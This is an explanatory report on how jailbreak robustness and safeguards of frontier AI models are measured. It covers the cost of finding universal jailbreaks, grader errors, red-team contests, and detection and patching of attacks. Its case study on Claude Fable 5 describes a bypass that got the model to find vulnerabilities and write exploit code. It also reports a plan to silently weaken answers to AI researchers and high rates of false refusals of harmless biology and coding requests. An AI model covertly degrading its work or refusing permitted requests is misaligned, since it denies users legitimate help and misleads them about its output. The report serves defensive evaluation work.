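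The attacker saves money by screening. Each candidate gets eight requests, and only those that succeed on at least half of them go on to a full test of 103. This is the sample needed to tell a success rate of 85% from one of 75% with reasonable confidence. If a share s of candidates survive the screen, and the first eight results count towards the full test,

n = 8 + s × (103 − 8)

Suppose a request costs 10 cents, 5% of 1,000 candidates pass the screen, W is 10 and R is 1.5. The attacker makes an average of 12.75 requests per candidate and tries about 100 candidates. After the correction for near-duplicates, the expected cost is about $191.

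By this method, Grok costs $102 to $206 to break in the four domains where the search found universal jailbreaks, and Gemini costs $307 to $581. Removing the screen from the search procedure raises the estimate for Gemini's cyber domain from $581 to about $6,200. The order of the models stayed the same when Timm and colleagues varied the settings, so the ranking is more reliable than the dollar estimates.

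The ranking of domains is less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, with an average spend of $24 per jailbreak, but in the appendix cyber is the most expensive of Grok's four broken domains. The two methods treat near-duplicates and borderline successes differently, which may explain the reversal. Still, a developer using these figures to decide which filter to improve first would get opposite answers from the two methods.

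The cost of breaking a model also depends on what the company charges for its API. If SpaceXAI, Grok's developer, halved its prices, breaking Grok would cost half as much, even if its safeguards stayed the same.

### Why "none found" gives only a lower bound

For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, no candidate came close enough to count, so W is practically zero and the formula gives an unlimited cost. Timm and colleagues replace W with about 3, because a search that should find three jailbreaks on average still has a 5% chance of finding none. By the same reasoning, zero successes in n trials give an upper bound of 3/n on the success rate. After 1,000 random candidates without a success, at most about 0.3% of the possible combinations are likely to be universal jailbreaks, so an attacker would need to try at least 333 on average. The researchers put the cost of such a search at more than $14,200.

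That bound applies to the average cost, and some attackers will spend less. If exactly 0.3% of combinations worked, an attacker would have about a 10% chance of finding one in the first 35 tries.

The bound also depends more on the amount of testing than on the model. If FAR.AI tested twice as many candidates and still found nothing, the bound would double without any change to the safeguards. Timm and colleagues report the same $14,200 bound for every combination of model and domain where they found nothing, including biology on Grok and Gemini. Readers therefore can't use the bound to tell whether Fable 5 is stronger than GPT-5.6 Sol, or whether Grok's biology safeguards are as good as theirs.

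More importantly, the bound covers only the kinds of attack tested. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which use the model's replies to improve the next attempt, because running them across so many goals would have cost too much. They acknowledge that these attacks can be especially effective against the most robust systems, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The exclusion therefore matters most for the two models with the best results. In Franco's study, adaptive search got harmful answers from Fable 5 in about 5% of attempts, but that study covered a wider range of subjects and did not require one jailbreak to work on most of them.

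The two kinds of test gave very different results for GPT-5.5. FAR.AI tried all 1,500 candidates on it and found no universal jailbreak in any domain, but AISI's experts had found one for cyber requests in six hours. The New York Times reports that AISI staff below senior level earn up to about $195,000, so six hours of one person's time would cost around $650 (assuming 1,800 working hours a year). That estimate excludes computing and years of training, but it is far below $14,200. OpenAI had updated its safeguards between the two tests, so both results may be correct.

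### Errors in the leaderboard's grader

An automated grader decided which answers counted as harmful. Members of FAR.AI's red team checked it by labelling 600 answers by hand. After reviewing the disagreements, they found that the grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless answers and missed 23.6% of the harmful ones. Timm and colleagues say they may therefore have undercounted jailbreaks.

The grader's errors could cause effective jailbreaks to miss the 75% cut-off. If the errors were spread evenly, a jailbreak that actually worked on 90% of goals would score about 69%. It would have to work on about 98% of goals to score 75%. In biology, where the grader missed a third of the harmful answers, even a perfect jailbreak would score only 67%.

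This may help explain why the search found no universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro. It can't be the whole explanation, because ten of the expert's candidates did pass in biology on the older Grok 4.3. The errors are evidently not spread evenly, and the grader may miss fewer answers when a jailbreak works well. Both companies' APIs also blocked more than 80% of the plain biology requests before the model could answer.

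Nobody has measured the miss rate for the strongest systems. The hand-labelled sample included 200 answers from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but none of them was harmful. It had no answers from Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Counting prompts instead

A tester can measure an attacker's effort without estimating prices or wages by counting the prompts sent to the target. Every attack has to send prompts, an outsider can count them, and real attackers can't send unlimited numbers because companies set rate limits and close accounts. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven attacks using ASR@B, the share of harmful requests that get at least one harmful answer within B prompts.

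The prompt budget can decide which attack looks stronger, as in Nguyen and colleagues' tests. Against Llama 3.1 8B, one attack succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five prompts, and another on 43.5%. Within 100 prompts, the first reached 91.5% and the second 96.0%. The smaller budget is more relevant to an assistant whose developer closes suspicious accounts quickly, and the larger one to an open model running on the attacker's own computer. Publishing success rates across the full range of budgets would serve both cases.

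He and colleagues also report the average number of prompts each attack needed, up to 100. A failed attack counts as 100, so this average has the same weakness as FAR.AI's lower bound. One attack never succeeded against one of the models, so its average against that model is 100, however many prompts it would have taken to succeed.

Counting prompts to the target also leaves out calls to the second model that some attacks use to prepare each prompt. The attack that needed the fewest prompts on average relied heavily on such a model. He et al. count these calls separately. Their measure does not cover prompt length, API prices or the labour of designing an attack by hand, and they did not test attacks that take place over several turns of a conversation.

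Public competitions provide a similar figure for human attackers. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* covers contests run by a company that pays people to break AI models. In one set of results for 26 models, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8%, or about one in 36, succeeded. In the November 2026 contest, the success rate ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra (about 330 attempts per success) to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (about nine).

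Gray Swan also tests new models on private sets of attacks. It puts the chance of a single attempt succeeding on chemical weapons requests at 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon, both tested in November. For biological weapons, the figures are 2.9% and 6.2%. These rates count individual successes. Finding a jailbreak that works on most requests in a domain would normally take much longer.

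### Skill, tools and prior knowledge

Gray Swan's results also varied widely between participants. Only 1,179 of the 4,508, about 26%, broke a model. Those who did averaged about 133 successes each, presumably because many of them reused methods that worked. A company could hire several testers from the unsuccessful majority and truthfully report that none of them broke its model.

The number of attempts an attacker can make in an hour depends on their tools. When The New York Times visited AISI, a chatbot refused a request from four experts, who then used their own software to send thousands of prompts until it complied. With that software, they may make more attempts in an hour than a person typing by hand could make in a month. FAR.AI likewise warns that its prices are for an attacker who already has its software.

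Prior knowledge may be the largest factor. AISI's two results differ 40-fold partly because the ten-minute result measured the time to find and apply a public attack, while the seven-hour result included inventing a new one. Anyone who learned the new attack afterwards could presumably have used it much faster, at least until the developer fixed the weakness.

A new attack method can make an old effort figure obsolete. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated attack that got past Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which had withstood about 3,700 hours of public testing in which testers fully succeeded only once. That figure is still an accurate record of what people achieved in 2025, but it no longer indicates how much work an attacker with the new method would need to do. An effort figure is most useful when reported with its date, the testers' experience and the methods they already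 knew.

### What a price leaves out

The price of finding a jailbreak doesn't measure how much damage it could do. According to WIRED, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind objected that the leaderboard is not a comprehensive assessment of Gemini's safety because jailbreaks differ in severity. FAR.AI required detailed, relevant answers but did not check whether they were accurate or would have helped an attacker. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, has proposed grading each jailbreak by the capabilities it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. A jailbreak that costs $58 to find could rank lower on that scale than one that costs $20,000.

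None of these figures measures how much the safeguards hinder legitimate users. The leaderboard, for example, includes no legitimate requests. Fable 5's filters stopped every plain harmful request in the test before the model could answer. GPT-5.6 Sol's filters stopped fewer than 3% of the openly harmful and technical chemistry requests, and the model itself refused the rest. The two systems have the same score, but chemists might find one much more frustrating than the other.

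Anthropic reports that it has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Claude Fable 5.1. It chose a wider safety margin for cybersecurity because the model is better at hacking, and the model's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of Claude Opus 5. A security tester choosing between the two would also need to know how often each one interrupts authorised work.

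## What happened in live use: Claude Fable 5 in 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Within three days it had changed one set of safeguards and, because of a US government order, withdrawn the model. It restored the model on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier and introduced a less restrictive biology classifier in August. Anthropic explained these changes publicly but gave few numbers, so we know the direction of several effects but not their size.

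### The launch and the safety margin

Anthropic released the underlying model in two forms. Mythos 5 went to a small group of security and infrastructure organisations, without the cyber safeguards. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). In the apps, flagged requests fell back to Claude Opus 4.8. The API refused them unless the customer had set up a fallback, as Anthropic explains in the system card.

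The safeguards had done well in tests before the launch. A bug bounty produced no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours. Another outside tester sent harmful cyber requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques, and Fable 5 complied with none of them. But the UK's AISI made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short test.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains the "safety margin" behind the launch settings. The company deliberately sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. It made the margin for cyber requests much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

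A margin helps because attackers try to make harmful requests look harmless. Suppose a disguise lowers a harmful request's score from 0.9 to 0.6. A classifier with a threshold of 0.7 would let the request through, but one with a threshold of 0.5 would block it. The lower threshold would also block every legitimate request that scores between 0.5 and 0.7.

The margin also limits what an attacker gains from a small weakness in the classifier. Anthropic calls a jailbreak "minor" if it helps the attacker only with tasks inside the margin, which are very unlikely to be harmful. A "narrow harmful" jailbreak helps with one specific dangerous task, which is still far less than a universal jailbreak provides.

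To a user, a block inside the margin is a false refusal, but the classifier has done what Anthropic set it to do. A more accurate classifier won't remove these refusals unless Anthropic also narrows the margin.

Biology had the broadest restrictions. Anthropic later said it had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Opus 4.8 answered the blocked queries instead.

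### Hidden safeguards for AI development

Anthropic took a different approach to requests for help with building leading language models. The original system card said that the system would weaken Fable 5's answers without notifying users, rather than fall back to another model. It would do this by altering the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations or fine-tuning a small part of it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert quotes the passage in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026).

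*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic gave its reasons. Anthropic said that users can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. It could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

An attacker who sees every block can keep rewording a request until the blocks stop, so the developer needs a wide margin between the blocking threshold and the requests it wants to stop. If the assistant instead gives weakened answers that the attacker can't tell from ordinary poor ones, the attacker learns much less from each attempt, and the developer can set the threshold closer to those requests.

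But a hidden false positive does more damage than a visible one. The blog post *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* points out that users can work around a mistaken block if they see it, but can't detect a silently weakened answer. In the earlier cost formula for choosing a threshold, hiding the safeguard lowers the false-positive rate f but raises the cost c of each false positive. Halving f would still leave users worse off if c more than doubled.

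The post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* argues that the border between building leading models and other AI research, including safety research, is extremely blurry. The estimate that the safeguard affects 0.03% of traffic doesn't resolve this objection, because the affected requests would come mostly from one profession. If work on training AI models made up 0.3% of traffic, the safeguard would weaken the responses to one in ten of those requests.

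Hidden safeguards also undermine measurement. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that critics worried academic researchers could no longer benchmark the model. A researcher who got a poor answer would not know whether the model lacked the ability or the safeguard had held it back. People outside Anthropic also could not have checked the claim of very few false positives, because affected users would not have known to complain.

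Anthropic reversed the policy late on 10 June, the day after the launch, and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests about AI development would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers, as its earlier argument for hiding them had implied. The 0.03% estimate was for the hidden version, so it can't be used to estimate how often the visible one triggers. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop this category of refusals altogether.

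### How often the safeguards interrupted people

At launch, Anthropic reported that safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions in live use. Outside testers reported much higher rates on their own questions, and *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026) collects several of these reports. An anonymous author also put 120 multiple-choice exam questions to Fable 5 and published the results as *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*.

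| Rate | Share of what | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | Sessions in live use | Anthropic |
| About 0.03% | Traffic, for the hidden AI-development safeguard only | Anthropic (estimate) |
| About 8% | Tasks in a general test of ten benchmarks | Artificial Analysis |
| 9% | Questions in Humanity's Last Exam | Outside testers |
| About 35% | Tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | The test's own evaluators |
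| 36% | 120 exam questions in eight subjects | Anonymous author |
| Nearly 100% | Biology and cybersecurity questions | Vals AI |

These figures measure different things, so they don't contradict one another. None of them can be compared with the 0.05% of production queries that Cunningham and colleagues reported for their final system, because Fable 5's classifiers cover far more subjects.

The overall block rate of 36% in the anonymous test depends heavily on the choice of questions. Half of the 120 questions were about high-school biology, college chemistry, college medicine or virology, and the classifiers blocked 43 of these 60 (72%). They blocked none of the other 60, which were about mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security. At the same rates, someone who made 2% of their requests about the first four subjects would have about 1.4% of all their requests blocked.

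With only 15 questions per subject, comparisons between subjects are weak evidence. The author stresses that the classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology but only 11 of the 15 on virology, the more dangerous subject. If both subjects were equally likely to trigger a block, a gap that large would appear about 10% of the time. The evidence that the classifiers blocked most high-school biology questions is stronger. Fifteen blocks out of 15 would be unlikely if the true block rate for such questions were below about 82%, and Anthropic says it blocked almost all biology at launch. Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions, so not all Anthropic models refuse them.

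Individual users' reports are less useful for estimating rates. On 10 June, Understanding AI's writer asked Fable 5 "What is protein?" and got a fallback, though the same question later worked. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* gives more cases and reports that Anthropic acknowledged making the safeguards too stringent. Such reports prove that a block happened but not how common blocks were, because people post about surprising refusals and rarely about ordinary answers. On a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day, a false-positive rate of 0.001% would still produce 1,000 mistaken blocks daily, enough to fill a social media feed with complaints. The protein example is more informative than most because a classifier that flags such a basic question probably flags many others.

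#### What a fallback cost the user

Vals AI scored Fable 5 twice, once with Opus 4.8 answering the questions that the classifiers flagged and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score barely changed, from 75.14% to 74.92%. The score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56%. The classifiers must have flagged at least 37% of the GPQA Diamond questions, because Opus 4.8 correctly answered about that share.

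The higher score is closer to what a scientist would have experienced in the apps, and the lower score is closer to what they would have experienced using the API without a fallback. The same classifiers would have triggered equally often in both cases. The comparison supports Anthropic's view that fallback is much better for the user than refusal, at least on exam questions that Opus 4.8 can already answer.

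The benefit is less clear for long tasks. In Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards diverted work to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so differences in difficulty may explain some of the gap. The switch could happen in the middle of a task, and the software recorded it in a separate log, so a tester who read only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with Opus 4.8's work.

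### The Amazon report and the shutdown

Amazon researchers found a way to prompt Fable 5 so that it identified several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of the researchers' report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. The order barred Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access, whether inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

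The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an official who said the administration spent hours early that Friday trying to get the company to pull the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The formal letter arrived at about 5:30 p.m., and users had lost Fable 5 by about 10 p.m.

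David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the government had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*). Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reports that Amodei argued in several calls with officials that the bypass was narrow.

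Fable 5 was unavailable for about 18 days. A daily user lost roughly as much access to it as they would if 5% of their sessions fell back to Opus 4.8 over a year. Opus 4.8 remained available during the shutdown. Measures of false refusals don't normally include shutdowns, but this one was the largest interruption of the year for legitimate users.

### Whether the bypass mattered

Anthropic argued that the bypass gave attackers nothing new. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* quotes the company describing the vulnerabilities as minor and previously known. When Anthropic then tried the same work on weaker models, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested on the exploit, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. If Anthropic's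 findings are correct, an attacker could have got these results without Fable 5.

The government was concerned that the models' advanced cyber abilities would reach people who should not have them. Anthropic had released the model to the public only because it trusted the safeguards to withhold those abilities. Within three days, somebody had got the model to do security work that the safeguards were meant to block. From this point of view, the safeguard's failure matters more than the particular vulnerabilities, because the same method might get the model to do more dangerous work.

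Both sides can be right about the facts because they apply different measures. The bypass was a failure of the safeguards when measured by block rate. According to Anthropic, it was not a successful attack, because the answers gave attackers no harmful capability they didn't already have.

The main unanswered question is whether the technique would have worked on tasks that Fable 5's underlying model can do and weaker models cannot. The comparison with weaker models covers only the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, so it can't settle this. A better test would apply the technique to harder tasks and count how many it works on. Anthropic says the technique exposed no cyber capability unique to Mythos-level models, but its announcement includes no results from such a test.

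Some evidence favours Anthropic. The company says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the incident and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. CAISI had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, since it belongs to the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. But this is Anthropic's account of CAISI's view, and a strong system can still have a serious gap. Anthropic also stressed that no tester had found a universal jailbreak in thousands of hours of red-teaming, and FAR.AI searched for one and found none. This is consistent with Amazon's result, because these testers were looking for a broader kind of failure.

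Anthropic's wide margin made a report like this more likely, because blocking more harmless tasks creates more ways to get past the block without reaching anything dangerous. If Anthropic had allowed routine vulnerability hunting, the same answers would have counted as normal service. Simply counting reported bypasses would therefore penalise a cautious developer, which is one reason to grade bypasses by severity, as Anthropic and its partners have since proposed.

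The government's response does not measure the jailbreak's severity either, because no agreed standard existed for when a jailbreak should lead to government action, and other concerns may have played a part. Tom's Hardware mentions reports that a Chinese group had gained access to the model, although Anthropic told reporters that the White House had not raised Chinese access to Mythos with it.

### The July classifier

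The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the remaining cases the model may give information too vague to help an attacker.

Anthropic did not publish the number of trials or say how well the classifier handles reworded versions of the technique. Attackers will change a method that stops working, so the block rate for later versions is probably lower than 99%. Tehabsim and colleagues' experiments showed that a targeted fix can make a detector worse at catching other attacks. Anthropic's figure covers only one technique, so it can't show whether that happened here.

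The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how many more, but even a small increase would affect many people because coding is a common use. If Fable 5 handled 1,000,000 legitimate coding requests a day and ten other requests used Amazon's technique, a classifier that blocked all ten but raised the false-positive rate by 0.1 percentage points would also block 1,000 more legitimate requests a day.

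If Anthropic is right about the bypass, those ten requests would have got only routine defensive help, so blocking them prevents little harm. The extra refusals are easier to justify if the technique could also have worked on more dangerous tasks. Anthropic also had a strong practical reason to accept them, because it wanted to get the model back into service.

### The August biology update

In early August, Anthropic replaced the biology classifier that had blocked almost everything. It rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's own tests, the new version reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. The system sent the remaining flagged requests to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

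The effect on false refusals depends on which requests count as legitimate. Suppose 1,000 biology requests all fell back at launch and 150 of them still do. Suppose also that 100 of the 1,000 are harmful or dual-use requests that Anthropic wants to block, and that the classifier still catches them all. False refusals then fell from 900 to 50, or about 94%. If 90 of those 100 requests came from researchers with a good reason to ask, the researchers would count a drop from 990 to 140, or about 86%.

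Little changed for researchers, because Fable 5 still fell back when asked about virology, toxicology and molecular design. Anthropic acknowledged that the model was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The change mostly benefited healthcare professionals and people asking about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Anthropic planned to serve researchers through trusted access, which gives vetted users a version with looser safeguards.

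Some ordinary users were dissatisfied. In *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Constantin (2026) quotes one observer's joke that the model "still refuses to answer how babies are made" and reports that some users' sessions had stopped in the middle of harmless tasks while Anthropic was adjusting the safeguards.

An 85% cut in fallbacks could come from a more accurate classifier, a higher threshold or both. Anthropic describes both. It says the classifier has become better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and its diagram shows the boundary moving so that more requests pass. To separate the two effects, Anthropic would have to run the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests and publish both block rates. It says only that it checked that the new classifier still "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use content, which could be true whether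 the block rate stayed the same or fell from, for example, 99% to 95%.

### From Fable 5 to Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *Claude Fable 5.2* presents the November version as the company's most capable model for technical work. The launch figure of under 5% of sessions is hard to apply to either version. Between the June launch and the November release, Anthropic changed the cyber and biology classifiers, the fallback model and the main model. The users had probably changed too. A biologist who met constant fallbacks in June may have stopped asking Fable biology questions, which would lower the fallback rate without any improvement in the classifier.

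Anthropic could remove this problem by running each new classifier and its predecessor on the same sample of real requests. It keeps business customers' traffic on these models for 30 days, so it could have tested the old and new biology classifiers on a sample from July. It would have deleted nearly all of the launch traffic by the August update, though.

The share of harmful requests that got through would be much harder to measure. Anthropic's announcements of these changes don't give that share or the number of attacks on the service. Reviewers could look for missed attacks in a random sample of answered requests, but the sample would have to be very large. If one request in 10,000 is harmful and the safeguards stop 95% of those, they would have to read about 200,000 answered requests, on average, to find one miss.

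## How quickly new attacks are found and closed

Developers rely on monitors, paid testers and outsiders to find new jailbreaks because reading a random sample of answered requests turns up very few missed attacks. Detection time matters because, under the earlier exposure formula, harmful answers accumulate for as long as a jailbreak works.

### The stages of the delay

The delay starts when somebody first uses a jailbreak successfully. The developer then has to notice the attack, reproduce it, judge how dangerous it is, build a fix, and check that the fix stops the attack and its obvious variants. Closure time covers every step after the developer notices the attack.

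The total time taken to find and close an attack doesn't show which stage was slow. Suppose two developers each take 14 days. The first notices the attack after one day and spends 13 days on the fix, while the second notices it after 13 days and fixes it in one. The first developer could have closed accounts or blocked the whole subject while it worked on the fix. The second couldn't respond to an attack it hadn't noticed, and hiring more engineers to build fixes would barely shorten its total.

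A developer may dispute that a reported attack is real. Shortly after the launch of Claude Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it with a prompt, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. A claim the developer rejects never enters its record of closure times. If the developer later accepts the claim, it can measure closure time from the first report or from its own confirmation, and starting from confirmation makes the response look faster.

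The developer can estimate when an attack was first used by training a classifier on the example it caught and running it over stored conversations, but only as far back as the logs go. If the developer keeps logs for 30 days and notices an attack 45 days after its first use, the oldest case it can find is 30 days old, and the measured latency is 15 days too short. The model's launch date sometimes limits how long an attack could have been in use. Fable 5 had been public for three days when the US government acted on Amazon's report, so nobody could have used the reported bypass on the public model for longer than that.

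### Why reported averages look too good

An average detection time covers only the attacks that someone has detected. Suppose ten new jailbreaks appear. The developer notices six of them after an average of four days, and the other four are still in use, unnoticed, after 100 days. The developer will report an average of four days, but the true average is at least 42 days.

Better monitoring can even make the reported figure worse. If the developer improves its monitors and finds the four old jailbreaks on day 100, its average rises from four days to about 42. Readers therefore need the number of detected attacks and their ages to tell whether a rising average means that detection has improved.

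The overlap between two independent detection channels gives a rough estimate of how many attacks both have missed. If log review finds 20 jailbreaks, a bounty programme finds 15, and five appear on both lists, the estimated total is 20 × 15 / 5, or 60. Together they found 30, so about 30 remain undetected. In practice, both channels tend to find the obvious attacks, which increases the overlap and makes the estimate too low.

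A developer can also have testers use new jailbreaks on a monitored system, so that it knows when each attack started and can time the alarms. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers its safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, includes a plan to run monitoring classifiers on traffic from the company's bug bounty and see how well they identify people who get past the filters. Paid testers have no reason to hide, though, so a monitor may catch them more easily than it would catch a criminal.

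### What each detection channel misses

Log review can use slower and larger classifiers than the live filter, because nobody is waiting for an answer. It still misses attacks that those classifiers don't recognise and conversations that the developer doesn't keep. It can also fail without anyone noticing. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* tested monitors built on models that reason before they answer. With a limit of 16 tokens (word fragments) per reply, three of these models used up the limit on reasoning and returned no valid score for any of 100 requests. Software that treats an empty reply as a default score would record these failures as ordinary results. One of the models, OpenAI's o3, needed about 46 tokens to score half of the benign requests and 117 to score half of the attacks, so a limit between those numbers would make the monitor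 fail more often on attacks than on benign requests.

Threat-intelligence teams look for threats outside the service. Anthropic pays vendors to watch public forums and black markets for working jailbreaks and for stolen API keys, which could give an attacker a trusted customer's access. This monitoring is likely to miss a jailbreak that its inventor keeps private or sells to a few buyers.

Bounties reach skilled people who might otherwise publish or sell what they find. In 2025, Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak. It calculated that the top prize came to $520 an hour for a 50-hour search, the average time for the four people who answered all eight questions in its public trial. But people mostly look for what the bounty rewards, so a programme for universal jailbreaks will yield few narrow ones.

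Outside researchers, such as those at AISI and Amazon, can find difficult attacks, but only while they have access and time, and their reports still have to reach someone who can act on them. People can also post jailbreaks publicly without any arrangement with the developer. These posts are a late warning, because anyone who reads them can use the jailbreak. The developer also has to pick out the real jailbreaks from many exaggerated claims.

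Anthropic forecast that, with these channels and quick fixes, a highly effective, publicly known universal jailbreak for these weapons would be available on at most one day in every five to ten. If each takes two days to close, a new one can become public at most once every 10 to 20 days. The forecast leaves out private jailbreaks. Anthropic considered those less of a threat because an attacker would have to find one well before any bounty hunter or hobbyist did, then keep it working for the weeks or months a weapons project takes.

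### How long fixes take

Developers publish few dates, but Anthropic has given enough figures to show where the time goes.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Train a new classifier on variants of a known jailbreak | 30–40 minutes |
| Evaluate the new classifier | 1–2 hours |
| Put it in service | Sometimes days |
| Adjust the classifiers, whole process | Often 1–10 days |
| Develop a new kind of defence | Weeks to months |
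| Fable 5 bypass, from the government's order to the new classifier in service | 19 days |

Training and testing take an afternoon, so faster training would save little time. When closing an attack takes ten days, most of that time must go to other work, such as understanding the report and deploying the fix.

The 19 days for Fable 5 are a poor measure of engineering speed, because Anthropic also had to satisfy the government before it could restore the model. They also don't measure exposure, which ended when Anthropic withdrew the model. Withdrawal is the fastest fix available, but it also stops all legitimate use.

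### Adapting a filter from a few examples

In *Rapid Response*, an early experiment on fast fixes, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a developer could do with a single captured attack. They used six known attack strategies against three models, each guarded by the open classifier Llama Guard 2. For each strategy, they gave a language model one successful jailbreak and had it make 1,000 attempts at writing imitations aimed at other harmful goals. They then used the imitations and a set of ordinary requests to update the defence in five ways.

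Retraining the classifier worked best. It cut the success rate of further attacks of the same kind more than 240-fold, and of unseen altered versions more than 15-fold. A filter made of text patterns also did well against the original attacks, but it lost much more of its effect against altered ones than the classifier did. When the classifier was retrained without the imitations, about 12% of attacks succeeded across both sets, compared with 1.3% when it had the full number.

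All five methods increased refusals of ordinary requests. The increase was small for the retrained classifier, partly because Peng and colleagues had reset its threshold to keep its refusal rate where it was before. They also trained and tested it on ordinary requests from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations, which the original classifier had probably never seen. A developer whose filter was already trained on its own traffic might see a larger increase.

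The experiment covers only the fixing stage. It assumes the developer can recognise a jailbreak after the assistant has answered it. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who know how the developer's response works may design attacks around it.

### Testing in time order

If a tester randomly splits attacks from different months into training and test sets, the detector is tested on the same methods it was trained on. In a time-ordered test, the tester trains the detector on attacks up to a certain date and scores it on later ones. This matches deployment, where a filter has to handle attacks that appear after its training.

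Anthropic ran a simple version of this test on about 16,000 prompts from its previous red-teaming, split into halves by date. It trained a classifier on imitations of the attacks in the earlier half, and the success rate of those in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Many of the later prompts were probably reworkings of earlier ones by the same people, so the test is more informative about persistent attackers than about new attackers with different ideas.

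In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 legitimate requests from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month's data, and the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months.

Weekly retraining removed most of this decline. With the false-positive rate fixed at 0.1%, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period and the retrained one caught 99.7%. The retrained detector was trained on its own classifications, yet it did as well as one that had human labels for every request. But it needed enough labelled data at the start. When it began with one week of labelled data instead of a month and was retrained monthly instead of weekly, it caught 95.6% at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, almost the same as a detector with no retraining (95.5%).

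These figures describe slow change in familiar attacks. About 3,000 of the 3,900 jailbreaks were made by combining 76 templates from one website with different harmful requests, so the same template could appear in both training and testing. The researchers did not know when each template came into use, so they used the day its votes on the website peaked. The retrained detector caught only 10% and 14% of the successful attacks from two automated methods that were absent from the data.

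### Noticing an unfamiliar kind of attack

Piet and colleagues built a second detector that tests what a prompt does rather than how it is worded. It takes prompts that led to a harmful-looking answer, replaces the harmful part of each with ten other harmful requests, and runs the resulting prompts on a separate small model. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the rest of the original prompt is probably a universal jailbreak. The detector caught 51% of the successful attacks by one of the two new methods and 79% by the other. Its 1% false-positive rate is too high for automatic blocking on a busy service, but the detector could flag prompts for human review. It isn't designed to find jailbreaks that work for only one request.

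Another approach looks for a change in the attacks as a group. Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, measure how unusual each attack prompt's internal activations would be for every known kind of attack. Let pₖ(x) be roughly the share of stored examples of kind k that are at least as unusual as prompt x. The evidence that the last W prompts are of a new kind is then

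min over k of (1/W) Σ −log pₖ(x)

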